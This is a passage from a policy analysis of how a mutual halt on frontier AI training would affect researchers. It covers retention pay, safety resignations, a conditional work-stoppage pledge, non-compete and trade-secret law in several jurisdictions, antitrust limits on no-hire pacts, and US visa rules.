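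Governments would need people to check that companies were obeying the halt. Britain's AI Security Institute has already hired senior people from frontier companies, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for the industry. Nonprofits compete for the same people. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, left Anthropic for METR, which evaluates AI models. A new inspectorate might need a few hundred experts in each country, and people who have trained models themselves are best able to detect hidden training.

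**Start-ups below the training limit** could become more attractive to researchers during a halt. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post recording an informal debate about pausing, one participant claims that capability research needs little compute, but that few small companies attempt it because investors expect the frontier companies to get there first. A limit on the largest models would remove that obstacle. The post's author, who favours a slowdown, expects small companies with specialised models to flourish under one, while the other participant thinks that rules on training would break down within three or four years. Neither offers data. Small companies could plausibly flourish if the halt only caps compute, since a few hundred experienced researchers could do useful work on efficient training at small firms, which are harder to monitor. A research ban would make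 most of this work illegal.

Many researchers whose shares have vested could afford to **leave AI altogether**. Some would take a year off and come back, and others might retire in their thirties. A long halt with no end date would presumably make permanent departures more common, because nobody would know when frontier training would resume.

The table gives guesses about where frontier researchers would be after a two-year mutual halt if their employers kept paying them and made up for part of their lost equity. The guesses start from SignalFire's estimate of normal turnover and leave out people who go abroad.

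| Where they would be after two years | Cap on training compute | Cap plus research ban |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 65–75% | 45–60% |
| Another frontier company | 10–15% | 5–10% |
| AI products and other AI start-ups | 5–10% | 10–15% |
| Chips, robotics or AI for science | 2–5% | 8–12% |
| Finance | 1–3% | 3–6% |
| Universities, government and nonprofits | 1–3% | 4–8% |
| Out of AI or not working | 2–4% | 4–8% |

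Under a compute cap, total departures would be close to what these companies normally see. Under a research ban they would be higher, and more of those leaving would go to places where they no longer trained large models. The weakest assumption is that employers keep paying their staff. If they laid people off, the figures in every row below the first two could double.

### Leaving on principle

Money does not explain every departure. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, two months before any of his stock would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that employees have to stay six months before vesting begins. On a grant like the one in the example, a researcher who quit when he did would give up $1 million due in two months and another $7 million due later. The size of Coxon's grant is not public, and he still holds equity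 in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He objected to the race, which he expected to force companies to cut corners. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One colleague who supported him, Evan Hubinger, leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company.

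A mutual halt would remove Coxon's main reason for leaving. It might bring back a few people who had resigned over safety, particularly if the companies had money for safety research. It would also give researchers who think faster progress does more good than harm a reason to leave. Nobody has a reliable count of either group, and the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are a poor guide to their size because signing required little of the signatories.

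Over time, a halt might therefore leave the companies with more cautious staff, as the most impatient people went elsewhere. That could help safety, but the people who left may include some of the best at making models stronger. A company might not find this out until training resumed.

Researchers with strong views can also change what their employer does without leaving. Curi reports that some OpenAI staff openly criticised a pro-AI political group, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, then dropped plans to give it another $25 million. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. On this account, any deal to slow down would need the support of the companies' scientists as well as their executives. Anthropic's staff may also have a formal say, as the company plans to give employees other than the founders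 a special class of stock with votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz calculates that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to choose most of the board.

Another idea is for researchers to start a halt themselves. Under a conditional pledge proposed in 2026, they would promise to stop working on stronger models for a set number of months, but only once enough people at all the frontier companies had made the same promise. A website would publish the number of pledges at each company, with the company names hidden. When the total reached the threshold, people could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The plan is modelled on an agreement among biologists not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

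The pledge is meant to solve the problem that Coxon faced. One resignation barely slows a company, but several hundred people stopping work together might. Signatories would not have to give up their jobs for good, but employers could dismiss them for refusing to work, and some foreign staff would then risk losing their visas. Researchers in China would face even greater risks. The organisers would also have to check that each signatory worked at a frontier company without revealing anyone's name to an employer.

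The strongest models at less cautious companies may be only two to five months behind the leaders', so a year-long stoppage would fail unless staff at those companies joined it. Researchers may also have less power to stop the work as AI systems do more of it. So far the pledge is only a proposal, and its author was unable to lead it. Many people have signed a statement that asks nothing of them, but there is no comparable evidence that hundreds would stop work.

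### What companies could do to keep people

The measures suggested in the 2023 post and its comments differ a good deal in cost and in how well they would hold anyone.

**Notice** costs the least. The post suggests a company could run an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether a pause will happen, and tell staff if one looks likely within a year. People could then plan, but they could also start looking for another job before the pause began. A listed company would also find it hard to tell thousands of employees without telling investors, because news of a likely halt would move its share price.

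**Cash in place of equity** directly addresses the problem in the worked example. If *k* fell to 0.25, the company would need to add only $0.5 million a year in cash per researcher to match the rival's offer. Replacing all $2 million a year of vesting equity for 1,000 researchers would cost $2 billion a year. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could afford this for a while. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, and a long halt could make those contracts much harder to pay for. Companies with less cash would run into trouble sooner. Lessin argues for shifting technology pay in general from equity toward cash bonuses, for reasons unrelated to a halt.

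**Share buybacks** would protect what employees had already earned. OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. Few investors would pay such a price after a halt began, so the company would have to use its own money or offer less. Buybacks might also weaken retention, because someone who has just received several million dollars for vested shares has less need of the job. Replacing unvested equity with cash paid on the original schedule would give them a reason to stay, and a bonus for being there when training restarts would do so more directly.

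**Paid leave** would keep an unhappy researcher from joining a rival, and the post suggests it could last for years. At a salary of $0.5 million, 1,000 people on leave would cost $0.5 billion a year, much less than replacing them would. Leave would do less to preserve a team's skills, since its members would not be working together, and some would get bored and resign anyway. A company that expected a long halt might do better to keep most of its researchers working on safety or efficiency, and save paid leave for those who refused both.

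## Can employment contracts and trade-secret law hold researchers in place?

Instead of paying researchers to stay, a company could try to hold them by contract, usually with a non-compete agreement, which bars a former employee from joining a rival for a set time. In California, where most American frontier researchers work, these agreements are almost never enforceable. Employers in Britain and China can enforce them for a year or more, though they often have to pay the former employee during that time.

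### Where a non-compete binds

California's Business and Professions Code § 16600 voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession. An amendment in force since January 2024 extends this to every employment non-compete, "no matter how narrowly tailored". The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a company that buys a start-up can still hold its founders to a non-compete.

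California's Business and Professions Code section 16600.5 makes a void clause unenforceable wherever the employee signed it, and lets the employee sue a company that tries to enforce it. Read literally, this would free a Google DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco from such a clause. But no Californian appeal court had tested the section by early 2025, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, and an English court might still act against someone with a home or savings in Britain.

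Most other states enforce non-competes of reasonable length and area, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to ban nearly all of them nationally. Becker's ASC's *FTC drops noncompete ban appeal* reports that a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, and that the commission abandoned its appeals on 5 September 2025. The vote was 3–1. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Texas judgment applies nationwide, so the commission cannot enforce the rule against any employer.

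Two bills in Congress would restrict non-competes. The Workforce Mobility Act would limit them for most workers, according to Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026), but all earlier versions failed. The other bill covers only workers below certain income thresholds. EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026) mentions a reported cutoff of $100,000 a year, which would exclude practically every frontier researcher. State legislatures have moved in both directions. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* describes a wave of new state laws that protect healthcare workers, while Florida passed an act in 2025 that lets employers hold highly paid staff to non-competes of up to four years.

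New York, where several AI companies have offices, has no general ban on non-compete agreements. The best recent guide to its law is *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Radha Jain, et al*. Jain and Joanna Cohen, two engineers at Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, left for Percepta, an AI start-up run by a former Palantir executive. Their contracts barred them for a year from doing their old job functions at any business "similar" to Palantir. Judge J. Paul Oetken applied New York's three-part test, under which a restriction must go no further than the employer's legitimate interests require, must not cause the employee undue hardship, and must not harm the public.

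Oetken accepted that one year was a reasonable length and that a company with customers worldwide did not need a geographical limit. But Palantir had customers in practically every industry, so almost any AI company would count as similar. When he asked which jobs the two engineers could lawfully take at Percepta, Palantir could suggest only janitor and chief operating officer. In February 2026 he found the clause probably unenforceable, but he ordered Jain and the executive not to recruit Palantir staff, and Cohen not to use documents she had sent to her own phone. Law360's *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Jain et al* records that the dispute went to private arbitration in May.

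A frontier company could probably write a clause that passes this test. Oetken said that similar wording might be enforceable in a clearly defined industry, and the law firm Neal & Leroy, in *Non-compete Enforceability in the AI Sector* (2026), advises employers to name competitors or product categories. Barring a pretraining specialist from pretraining work at four named rivals would be much narrower than Palantir's clause. Even a flawed clause can keep people from working for a rival for a time. The two engineers agreed not to work at Percepta while they waited for the ruling, which took about fifteen weeks.

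English law also treats a non-compete as void unless the employer can show that it protects something legitimate, such as confidential information, and lasts no longer than it needs to. Courts rarely allow more than twelve months. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes restrictions of several months at DeepMind, and a year of garden leave for some senior researchers. During garden leave, a departing employee is still paid but may not work for the old employer or a new one. A former employee said that a year was "forever in AI" and that few companies would hire someone who could not start for that long. The British government published options for reform in November 2025, including a cap on length and an outright ban, so these arrangements may not last.

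DeepMind's restrictions have not stopped people from leaving Google. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left in August 2026 to launch a start-up. Dean worked in California, where Google could not have enforced a non-compete against him.

In China, the Labour Contract Law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who handle confidential information, and the employer must pay compensation every month. Guidance from the labour ministry in September 2025 recommends at least 30% of the employee's former average monthly pay, or at least 50% if the restriction lasts more than a year. A two-year restriction at 50% costs the employer a full year's pay. Under a judicial interpretation in force since the same month, courts should not enforce a non-compete against someone who never had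 access to trade secrets, though that would exempt few frontier researchers. An employee can also ask a court to end the restriction if the employer fails to pay for three months.

| Place | Can an employer enforce a non-compete? | Longest likely term | Must the employer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, except on the sale of a business | None | Not applicable |
| New York | Yes, if reasonable | About a year, sometimes more | No, though payment helps |
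| Florida | Yes, for highly paid staff | Four years | Only for garden leave |
| Britain | Yes, if reasonable | About a year | No, but large employers often do |
| China | Yes, for staff with confidential knowledge | Two years | Yes, monthly |

### What a Californian employer can still enforce

A Californian company can still sue over trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, training code and data-mixture recipes would qualify. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies increasingly use these suits against rivals and former employees, partly because AI technology has little other legal protection.

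The best-known example began when Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who planned to join OpenAI. In *X.AI Corp v. Xuechen Li* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary order enforcing Li's confidentiality agreement. He had to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. He also could not do any generative-AI work for OpenAI or another competitor, or even discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. While it lasted, this ban was as strict as a non-compete, although California is the state most hostile to non-competes. The order was due to expire after five weeks unless the court extended it.

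xAI did much worse against OpenAI itself. Its lawsuit claimed that departing staff had taken source code for Grok, its chatbot, to their new employer. Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight people who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Two of them had copied code to personal devices, but the Daily Journal quotes her finding that nothing indicated OpenAI had told them to. xAI tried again with an argument about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her answer, which was that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. On 15 June she dismissed the case for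 good and said it would be "futile" for xAI to continue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

Employers do better when they can prove that someone took specific material. In April 2026 a federal judge in California ordered an AI data company not to use or destroy information it had allegedly obtained from a competitor by interviewing and then hiring one of its employees (Mealey's, *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms*, 2026). Employees can also be prosecuted. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for copying confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China.

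Tacit knowledge is much harder to protect this way. A researcher who remembers that a certain learning-rate schedule failed at scale has copied nothing, and the boundary between an employer's secret and an employee's own skill is unclear. Some American courts accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, which holds that a new job can be so similar to the old one that the employee could not do it without using the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject it. Federal trade-secret law also forbids judges to block someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. So a Californian company could probably stop a departing researcher from taking its code to a rival, but could do little about the judgement the researcher had built up over years of training runs.

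The other tools available in California are weaker. Confidentiality terms outlast the job, but a company has to find out about a breach before it can act. Terms that bar former staff from recruiting old colleagues, like the ones Oetken enforced in New York, have mostly failed in Californian courts since 2018. A company can put someone on garden leave, but that person can resign and be free the same day. Vesting schedules do give people a reason to stay, though a weaker one if a halt cuts the share price.

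Some companies have tried putting non-competes in equity agreements governed by the law of Delaware, where many of them are incorporated. Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2026) describes a case in which the software company Payscale tried to enforce an 18-month nationwide ban against a former sales executive. A lower court dismissed the claim, but Delaware's Supreme Court revived it in 2026, holding that the dismissal came too early without deciding whether the ban was valid. California law would still protect staff in that state, so this matters more for frontier researchers who work elsewhere.

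### What happened to inventors when the law changed

Most comparisons between states that enforce non-competes, such as Ohio, and states that do not, such as California, are hard to interpret because the states differ in many other ways. Michigan offers a cleaner test because it changed its law, apparently by accident. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but a 1985 antitrust act repealed the ban along with a group of older statutes it replaced. Employers could suddenly enforce non-competes against inventors who had neither asked for the change nor expected it.

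In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared how often inventors changed employer in Michigan, before and after the state began enforcing non-competes, and in states that still refused to enforce them. They tracked job changes through patents, which list the inventors and usually the company that owns the patent, and allowed for the troubles of Michigan's car industry. Job changes in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The drop was about 16% for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, and about 15% for those whose skills were particular to their employer.

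Frontier researchers are mostly specialists, so the higher figure is probably the better guide. If American companies employ 5,000 of them and 15% leave in a normal year, which is the middle of the range that SignalFire's retention figures imply, that makes 750 departures. A 16% reduction would prevent 120 of them, and an 8% reduction would prevent 60. Enforceable non-competes would therefore slow movement a little, but most people who wanted to leave still would. The comparison is rough because patent records miss anyone who stopped inventing, and because car engineers in the 1980s didn't get offers worth millions of dollars.

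The clauses also affected where people went. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used the same change in the law and found that once Michigan employers could enforce non-competes, the state's inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce them. The effect was strongest for inventors with more collaborators and more influential patents.

Hawaii later made the opposite change, banning non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Starr and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the ban raised job mobility among these workers by about 11% and the pay of new hires by about 4%. Using employment records from 30 states, the paper also found that technology workers stayed longer in each job where enforcement was stricter, and were more likely to leave the state when they did move. This fits the Michigan results, although Hawaii's technology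 sector is tiny and far from any other labour market.

Other people stay where they are but change fields. For *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011), Marx interviewed 52 inventors in speech recognition, a branch of AI, and surveyed about 1,000 engineers. Those who had signed non-competes were more likely to take what he calls career detours, leaving their technical field for a while to avoid a lawsuit. These detours often reduced their pay and left their skills out of date.

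### How these clauses would work during a halt

Companies wrote their non-competes while competing to train stronger models, but most would still apply during a halt. A typical clause bars work for a competitor, and OpenAI and Google would still compete for customers. DeepMind could keep a former researcher in London from doing product work at a rival, even though neither company was allowed to train a stronger model.

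A halt makes it harder to predict whether a court would enforce a restriction on joining a rival, because it both strengthens and weakens the employer's case. Normally a company's secrets go out of date within months, so the employee can argue that a year-long restriction is excessive. In a halt, the latest training methods would still be the latest two years later, so the company could argue for a longer restriction. But the rival could not lawfully use those methods until training resumed, so the employee could question what harm the restriction was preventing. The employee's argument seems stronger early in a long halt, and the company's seems stronger near the end, when every company would be preparing to restart.

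The clauses are also badly timed for a long halt. Under a one-year restriction, a researcher who resigned on the first day of a two-year halt could join a rival a year before training resumed. Someone who resigned three months before the end would be barred from joining one until nine months after training resumed. A company might want a clause that ran until a year after the restart, but English and New York judges would probably not enforce a restriction with no fixed end.

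Paying researchers not to join competitors is cheap when few people leave. At the same salary of $0.5 million a year, a company that lost 100 researchers and paid each to stay away for a year would spend $50 million. If a research ban doubled departures to 200 and the company paid each person for two years, the cost would be $200 million. Large companies could afford this, but they would be paying idle people while they had no new model to sell, and a smaller company might stop paying. In China, a company that missed three monthly payments could lose the ability to enforce its non-competes against the researchers it most wanted to keep from competitors.

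A company that laid off its pretraining team would probably get little sympathy from a court if it tried to keep those people from working elsewhere. New York courts have often refused to enforce non-competes against staff dismissed without cause. English courts release employees from non-competes if the employer has broken the contract, for example by dismissing them without proper notice, but a lawful redundancy does not automatically release them.

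Non-competes could do more harm than good for a government that wants to keep its expertise. If every company has stopped frontier training, a non-compete that also bars researchers from other AI work at rivals leaves them with finance, an unrelated field or no work, all of which erode the skills that the country hopes to have at the restart. The Michigan findings suggest that some people would instead go somewhere the clause was harder to enforce. Inventors in Detroit could move to another state, but a researcher in London might have to go abroad, perhaps to a non-party country where frontier training was still legal, and the employer would usually have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the clause there. Californian researchers would have less reason to leave, since they could take another AI job nearby.

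Under a halt agreement, governments could suspend non-competes for work that the halt allows, such as safety research and inspection, while leaving confidentiality terms in force. An inspectorate would need this exemption to hire people straight from the companies it inspects.

### An agreement not to hire each other's staff

Companies could also avoid the limits of non-competes by agreeing not to hire from one another until the halt ended. This would work even in California and would remove one of the main reasons executives fear a pause, but it would probably be illegal in the United States.

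The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, including in the labour market. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to approach each other's employees, and the companies settled by agreeing to stop. Workers then brought a class action on behalf of about 64,000 people, arguing that the promises had held down their pay. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a first settlement of $324.5 million with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel as too low, and in 2015 approved one of $415 million, or about $6,500 per worker before lawyers' fees.

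Frontier companies would risk much more. Suppose 5,000 researchers earn $2.5 million a year each in cash and shares, as in the earlier example, and a no-hire pact holds their pay down by 5% for two years. They would lose $1.25 billion, and because courts triple the damages in successful antitrust suits, the companies could owe $3.75 billion. Actual settlements are usually far smaller. A halt would also reduce demand for these researchers, so the two sides would argue about how much of any fall in pay came from the pact.

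The Justice Department has treated simple no-hire pacts as possible crimes since 2016, with mixed success. A nurse-staffing company pleaded guilty in 2022. But that year a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive, and in 2023 a judge threw out the case against six managers in the aerospace industry before it reached the jury. A written pact among the largest AI companies would be easier to prove than the pacts alleged in most of these cases.

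The companies would presumably defend themselves on safety grounds. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a national society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a group of competitors may not decide that competition is bad for the public. A narrow exception allows hiring limits that are reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project. If several companies lent staff to a shared safety laboratory, they could probably agree not to poach one another's people from it, but a pact covering their whole research workforce would be much harder to defend.

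Government approval would be the safer route. Congress could pass an exemption as part of the law that created the halt. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but nobody has used it to restrict whom companies may hire. Researchers would have good reason to oppose this, because it would take away their bargaining power just when a halt had weakened it. An American pact also would not stop them from taking jobs with foreign companies.

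## Would US visa rules and offers from other countries draw researchers abroad?

Immigration law can decide whether foreign researchers may stay in the United States. Most could stay through a halt if their company kept paying them. If the company dismissed them, they would generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave, and the government has proposed to abolish this grace period. Several other countries would welcome them, although few have the chips for frontier work.

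No company publishes how many of its frontier researchers hold temporary visas. If the share is 20 to 40%, which is a guess, 1,000 to 2,000 of 5,000 researchers in the United States need an employer to stay.

### What happens to an H-1B worker whose project stops

The H-1B is the main American work visa for foreign graduates. An employer sponsors a specific person for a specific job, for up to three years at a time and usually no more than six in total. Companies compete for 85,000 new places a year, of which 20,000 go to people with advanced degrees from American universities.

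If a halt leaves an H-1B researcher with no training runs to work on, the company's easiest option is to reassign them. If the new duties belong to the same occupation, as they probably would for a pretraining engineer who joins a security team, the company may not need to file anything. The company must file an amended petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that approves work visas, if the duties change substantially or the job moves to another city.

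The U.S. Department of Labor requires employers to keep paying H-1B workers the required wage for their occupation during "nonproductive time", such as when the company has no work for them, until they are genuinely dismissed. Employers do not have to pay workers who are unavailable for their own reasons, such as a voluntary request for time off, so a researcher who asked for unpaid leave to join a stoppage would lose this protection. The rule covers only wages, so the company would not have to compensate the researcher for a fall in its share price.

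To end its duty to pay wages, the company must notify both the worker and USCIS in writing that the job has ended and offer to pay the reasonable cost of the worker's journey home, according to the law firm Proskauer. An employer that skips these steps may owe back wages until the visa approval expires. For a researcher on $0.5 million a year with two years left, that could come to about $1 million.

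The 60-day grace period begins when the job ends, which USCIS has usually taken to mean the last day of pay. Shen (2026) describes the rule in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The worker keeps lawful status for up to 60 consecutive days, or until the approved stay ends if that comes sooner. The grace period does not itself authorize work, and a worker gets only one for each approval. Officials can shorten it, but Seyfarth notes that USCIS has rarely done so.

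The researcher needs a new employer to file a petition within those 60 days. They can start the new job as soon as it is filed, and the new company normally does not need another place under the annual limit. *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment*, a page that USCIS has since archived as out of date, said that some laid-off workers wrongly assume they must leave within 60 days. Some can instead apply to become a student, a visitor or a spouse's dependant. Most people in those categories cannot take an ordinary job, so a researcher who did this would be in the United States but not using their skills.

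The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed on 11 September 2026 to end the grace period for the H-1B, the O-1 and six other visa classes. It argues that someone's status should last only as long as the job that justified it. De Guzman (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* that some workers would become removable as soon as they lost their job. Shen objects that a single job loss could separate families and push skilled people out of the country. Comments closed on 10 November, and the proposal gives no effective date, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026).

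Losing the grace period would matter more during a halt, because several companies might dismiss people in the same month. Federal law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of most mass layoffs, and California has a similar rule. Companies could offer longer notice. Ninety days at full salary would cost about $123,000 for a researcher earning $500,000 a year, much less than the cost of replacing them. Researchers dismissed one at a time, with no notice, would be most at risk.

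### O-1 visas, recent graduates and the green-card queue

Some of the most accomplished researchers hold O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability. The government sets no annual limit on these visas, and the first approval can last up to three years. The Labor Department's rule on idle time does not apply to O-1 researchers, so a company could more easily put them on unpaid leave, although a long leave might put their status in doubt. They get the same 60 days after a dismissal, but unlike H-1B workers, they must wait for USCIS to approve the new petition before starting work. Employers can pay for a decision within about three weeks.

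Recent graduates often work on their student visas through optional practical training, which allows one year of work after a degree, plus two more if the degree is in science or technology. Graduates can be unemployed for no more than 90 days in total during the first year, or 150 days over all three years if they get the extension. During the extension, the employer must have a written training plan for the graduate, so a company could not keep them on the payroll with nothing to do. Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026) puts Chinese nationals at nearly a quarter of those on the science and technology extension in 2023, while people born in China received 12% of H-1B approvals that year.

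A green card gives permanent residence that doesn't depend on an employer. But Congress limits employment-based green cards to about 140,000 a year, including those for spouses and children, and people born in any one country can normally receive only 7% of them. An Indian-born researcher with a Canadian passport therefore still waits in the Indian queue. At the end of 2025, the government was reaching second-preference applicants who had joined the queue in 2013 if they were born in India, and in 2021 if they were born in China. In the first preference category, which includes outstanding researchers, applicants born in either country had waited three to four years.

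| Status | If the company has no work for the researcher | If the company dismisses the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | It must keep paying wages | Up to 60 days; work can restart once a new employer files |
| O-1 | No equivalent rule on wages | Up to 60 days; work can restart once USCIS approves a new petition |
| Optional practical training | The graduate may run out of permitted unemployment | 90 days of unemployment in total, or 150 with the extension |
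| Green card | No effect on residence | No effect on residence |

Once USCIS has approved an employer's green-card petition, a worker who loses their job normally keeps their original date in the queue and can use it with a new employer. Workers with an approved petition can also extend an H-1B beyond six years while they wait. Researchers with strong records can petition without an employer, and many frontier researchers would probably qualify. So the queue gives people a reason to stay, but it also keeps thousands of well-qualified people on temporary visas for years, and they would be the most exposed if a halt led to layoffs.

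### The $100,000 charge and other new limits

On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation that restricted the entry of new H-1B workers unless their employer paid $100,000. The government revoked no existing visas under it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. A month later, USCIS explained that the charge did not apply to people already in the country who were renewing an H-1B or changing to one, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*.

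Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is lawful. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, finding that it fell within the president's broad power to restrict entry. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin of Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He found that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. On 24 July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

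Trump extended the charge for another year on 18 September 2026, but twelve days later a judge in a separate case blocked it on procedural grounds. AIP reported on 23 November that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had suspended the charge while the litigation continued. DHS has also proposed a new fee. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit. Unlike the 2025 charge, the new fee would cover foreign students already in the United States who are moving into their first H-1B job.

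Neither charge would usually affect a dismissed researcher who moved straight to another American company, because that person already has an H-1B and counted toward the limit in an earlier year. But if a researcher spent the halt in Toronto and needed a new H-1B when training resumed, the American employer might have to pay the 2025 charge of $100,000. A frontier company could easily afford that for someone who earns $2.5 million a year in cash and shares, but a small start-up might not be able to.

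Other changes affect who can enter the US and who can return. According to Mercer's *Roundup* (2026), a rule issued in December 2025 replaced the random lottery for new H-1B places. The new system gives better odds to jobs that pay well for their occupation and area, which should help frontier companies. In August 2025, DHS proposed admitting students for fixed terms of up to four years, shorter than most doctorates. A travel ban that began in June 2025 covers most Iranians, among others, and in December 2025 USCIS put on hold pending applications from nationals of the listed countries. An Iranian researcher who lost a job during such a hold could find a new employer and still get no decision on a petition.

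### What happened when the United States admitted fewer people

The economist Britta Glennon has done the most relevant study of what companies do when they cannot get visas for workers. She matched confidential government surveys of American multinationals with their H-1B applications, and used two events to isolate the effect of the visas. In 2004 the annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt companies that relied on H-1B workers more than others. In 2007 and 2008, applications exceeded the limit so quickly that the government held lotteries, so chance determined which companies got their workers.

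Both comparisons showed companies hiring more people at their foreign offices when they got fewer visas. Glennon estimates that a multinational hired roughly 0.3 to 0.4 people abroad for each visa it was refused, or about 0.9 if it already operated in many countries. The effect was strongest in companies that did a lot of research, and much of the hiring was in Canada, India and China.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have research offices abroad, so the 0.9 figure is probably the better guide to how they would respond to visa limits in ordinary times. It is a weaker guide to a halt, because Glennon's companies were growing and still needed the work done, while a company under a mutual halt could not lawfully do the work in either Zurich or San Francisco. If the halt applied only to activities on American soil, however, companies would have a much stronger reason to move their researchers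 than a refused visa gave them. A one-sided halt would therefore need to cover American companies' foreign offices as well.

The economists Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo estimated that a sharp rise in US refusals of H-1B visas after 2017 raised applications for skilled immigration to Canada by roughly 30%. In July 2023 Canada offered open work permits, which are not tied to any employer, to 10,000 people with American H-1B visas. Applications filled the programme within two days. The response shows strong interest in having a fallback, but applicants could get the permit and keep their American job, so fewer than 10,000 people moved.

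Simon argues more broadly from the American record that sweeping restrictions push talent elsewhere and weaken the United States more than they weaken China. The evidence from Canada supports the claim that talent goes elsewhere. The claim that the United States is weakened more is harder to establish for frontier AI, where a few hundred people matter more than the total number of science graduates.

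The best survey of AI researchers is a 2019 one by Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and colleagues, with answers from 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The United States was the most popular destination for those who thought they might move, ahead of Britain and Canada. But about 69% of those working in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to AI research there, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada. Respondents rated professional opportunities highest among their reasons for moving.

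The survey is seven years old and predates both the $100,000 charge and the pay offers of 2025, so the percentages may have changed a lot, though professional opportunities are probably still as important. A halt would remove frontier training work, one of the main reasons researchers put up with US visa rules, but if the halt were mutual, most other countries would not have that work either.

### What other countries offer

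Britain is the easiest move for many frontier researchers, because Google DeepMind is in London and several American companies have offices there. The Global Talent visa lets recognised researchers work for up to five years without a sponsor, and in some cases settle permanently after three. A researcher who lost a job while on this visa could look for another without the 60-day deadline. Britain grants only about 4,000 of these visas a year, across all fields. In 2025 the government also set aside £54 million to bring 60 to 80 researchers to British institutions over five years. That is under £1 million per researcher, including research costs, which is less than many frontier researchers earn in a year.

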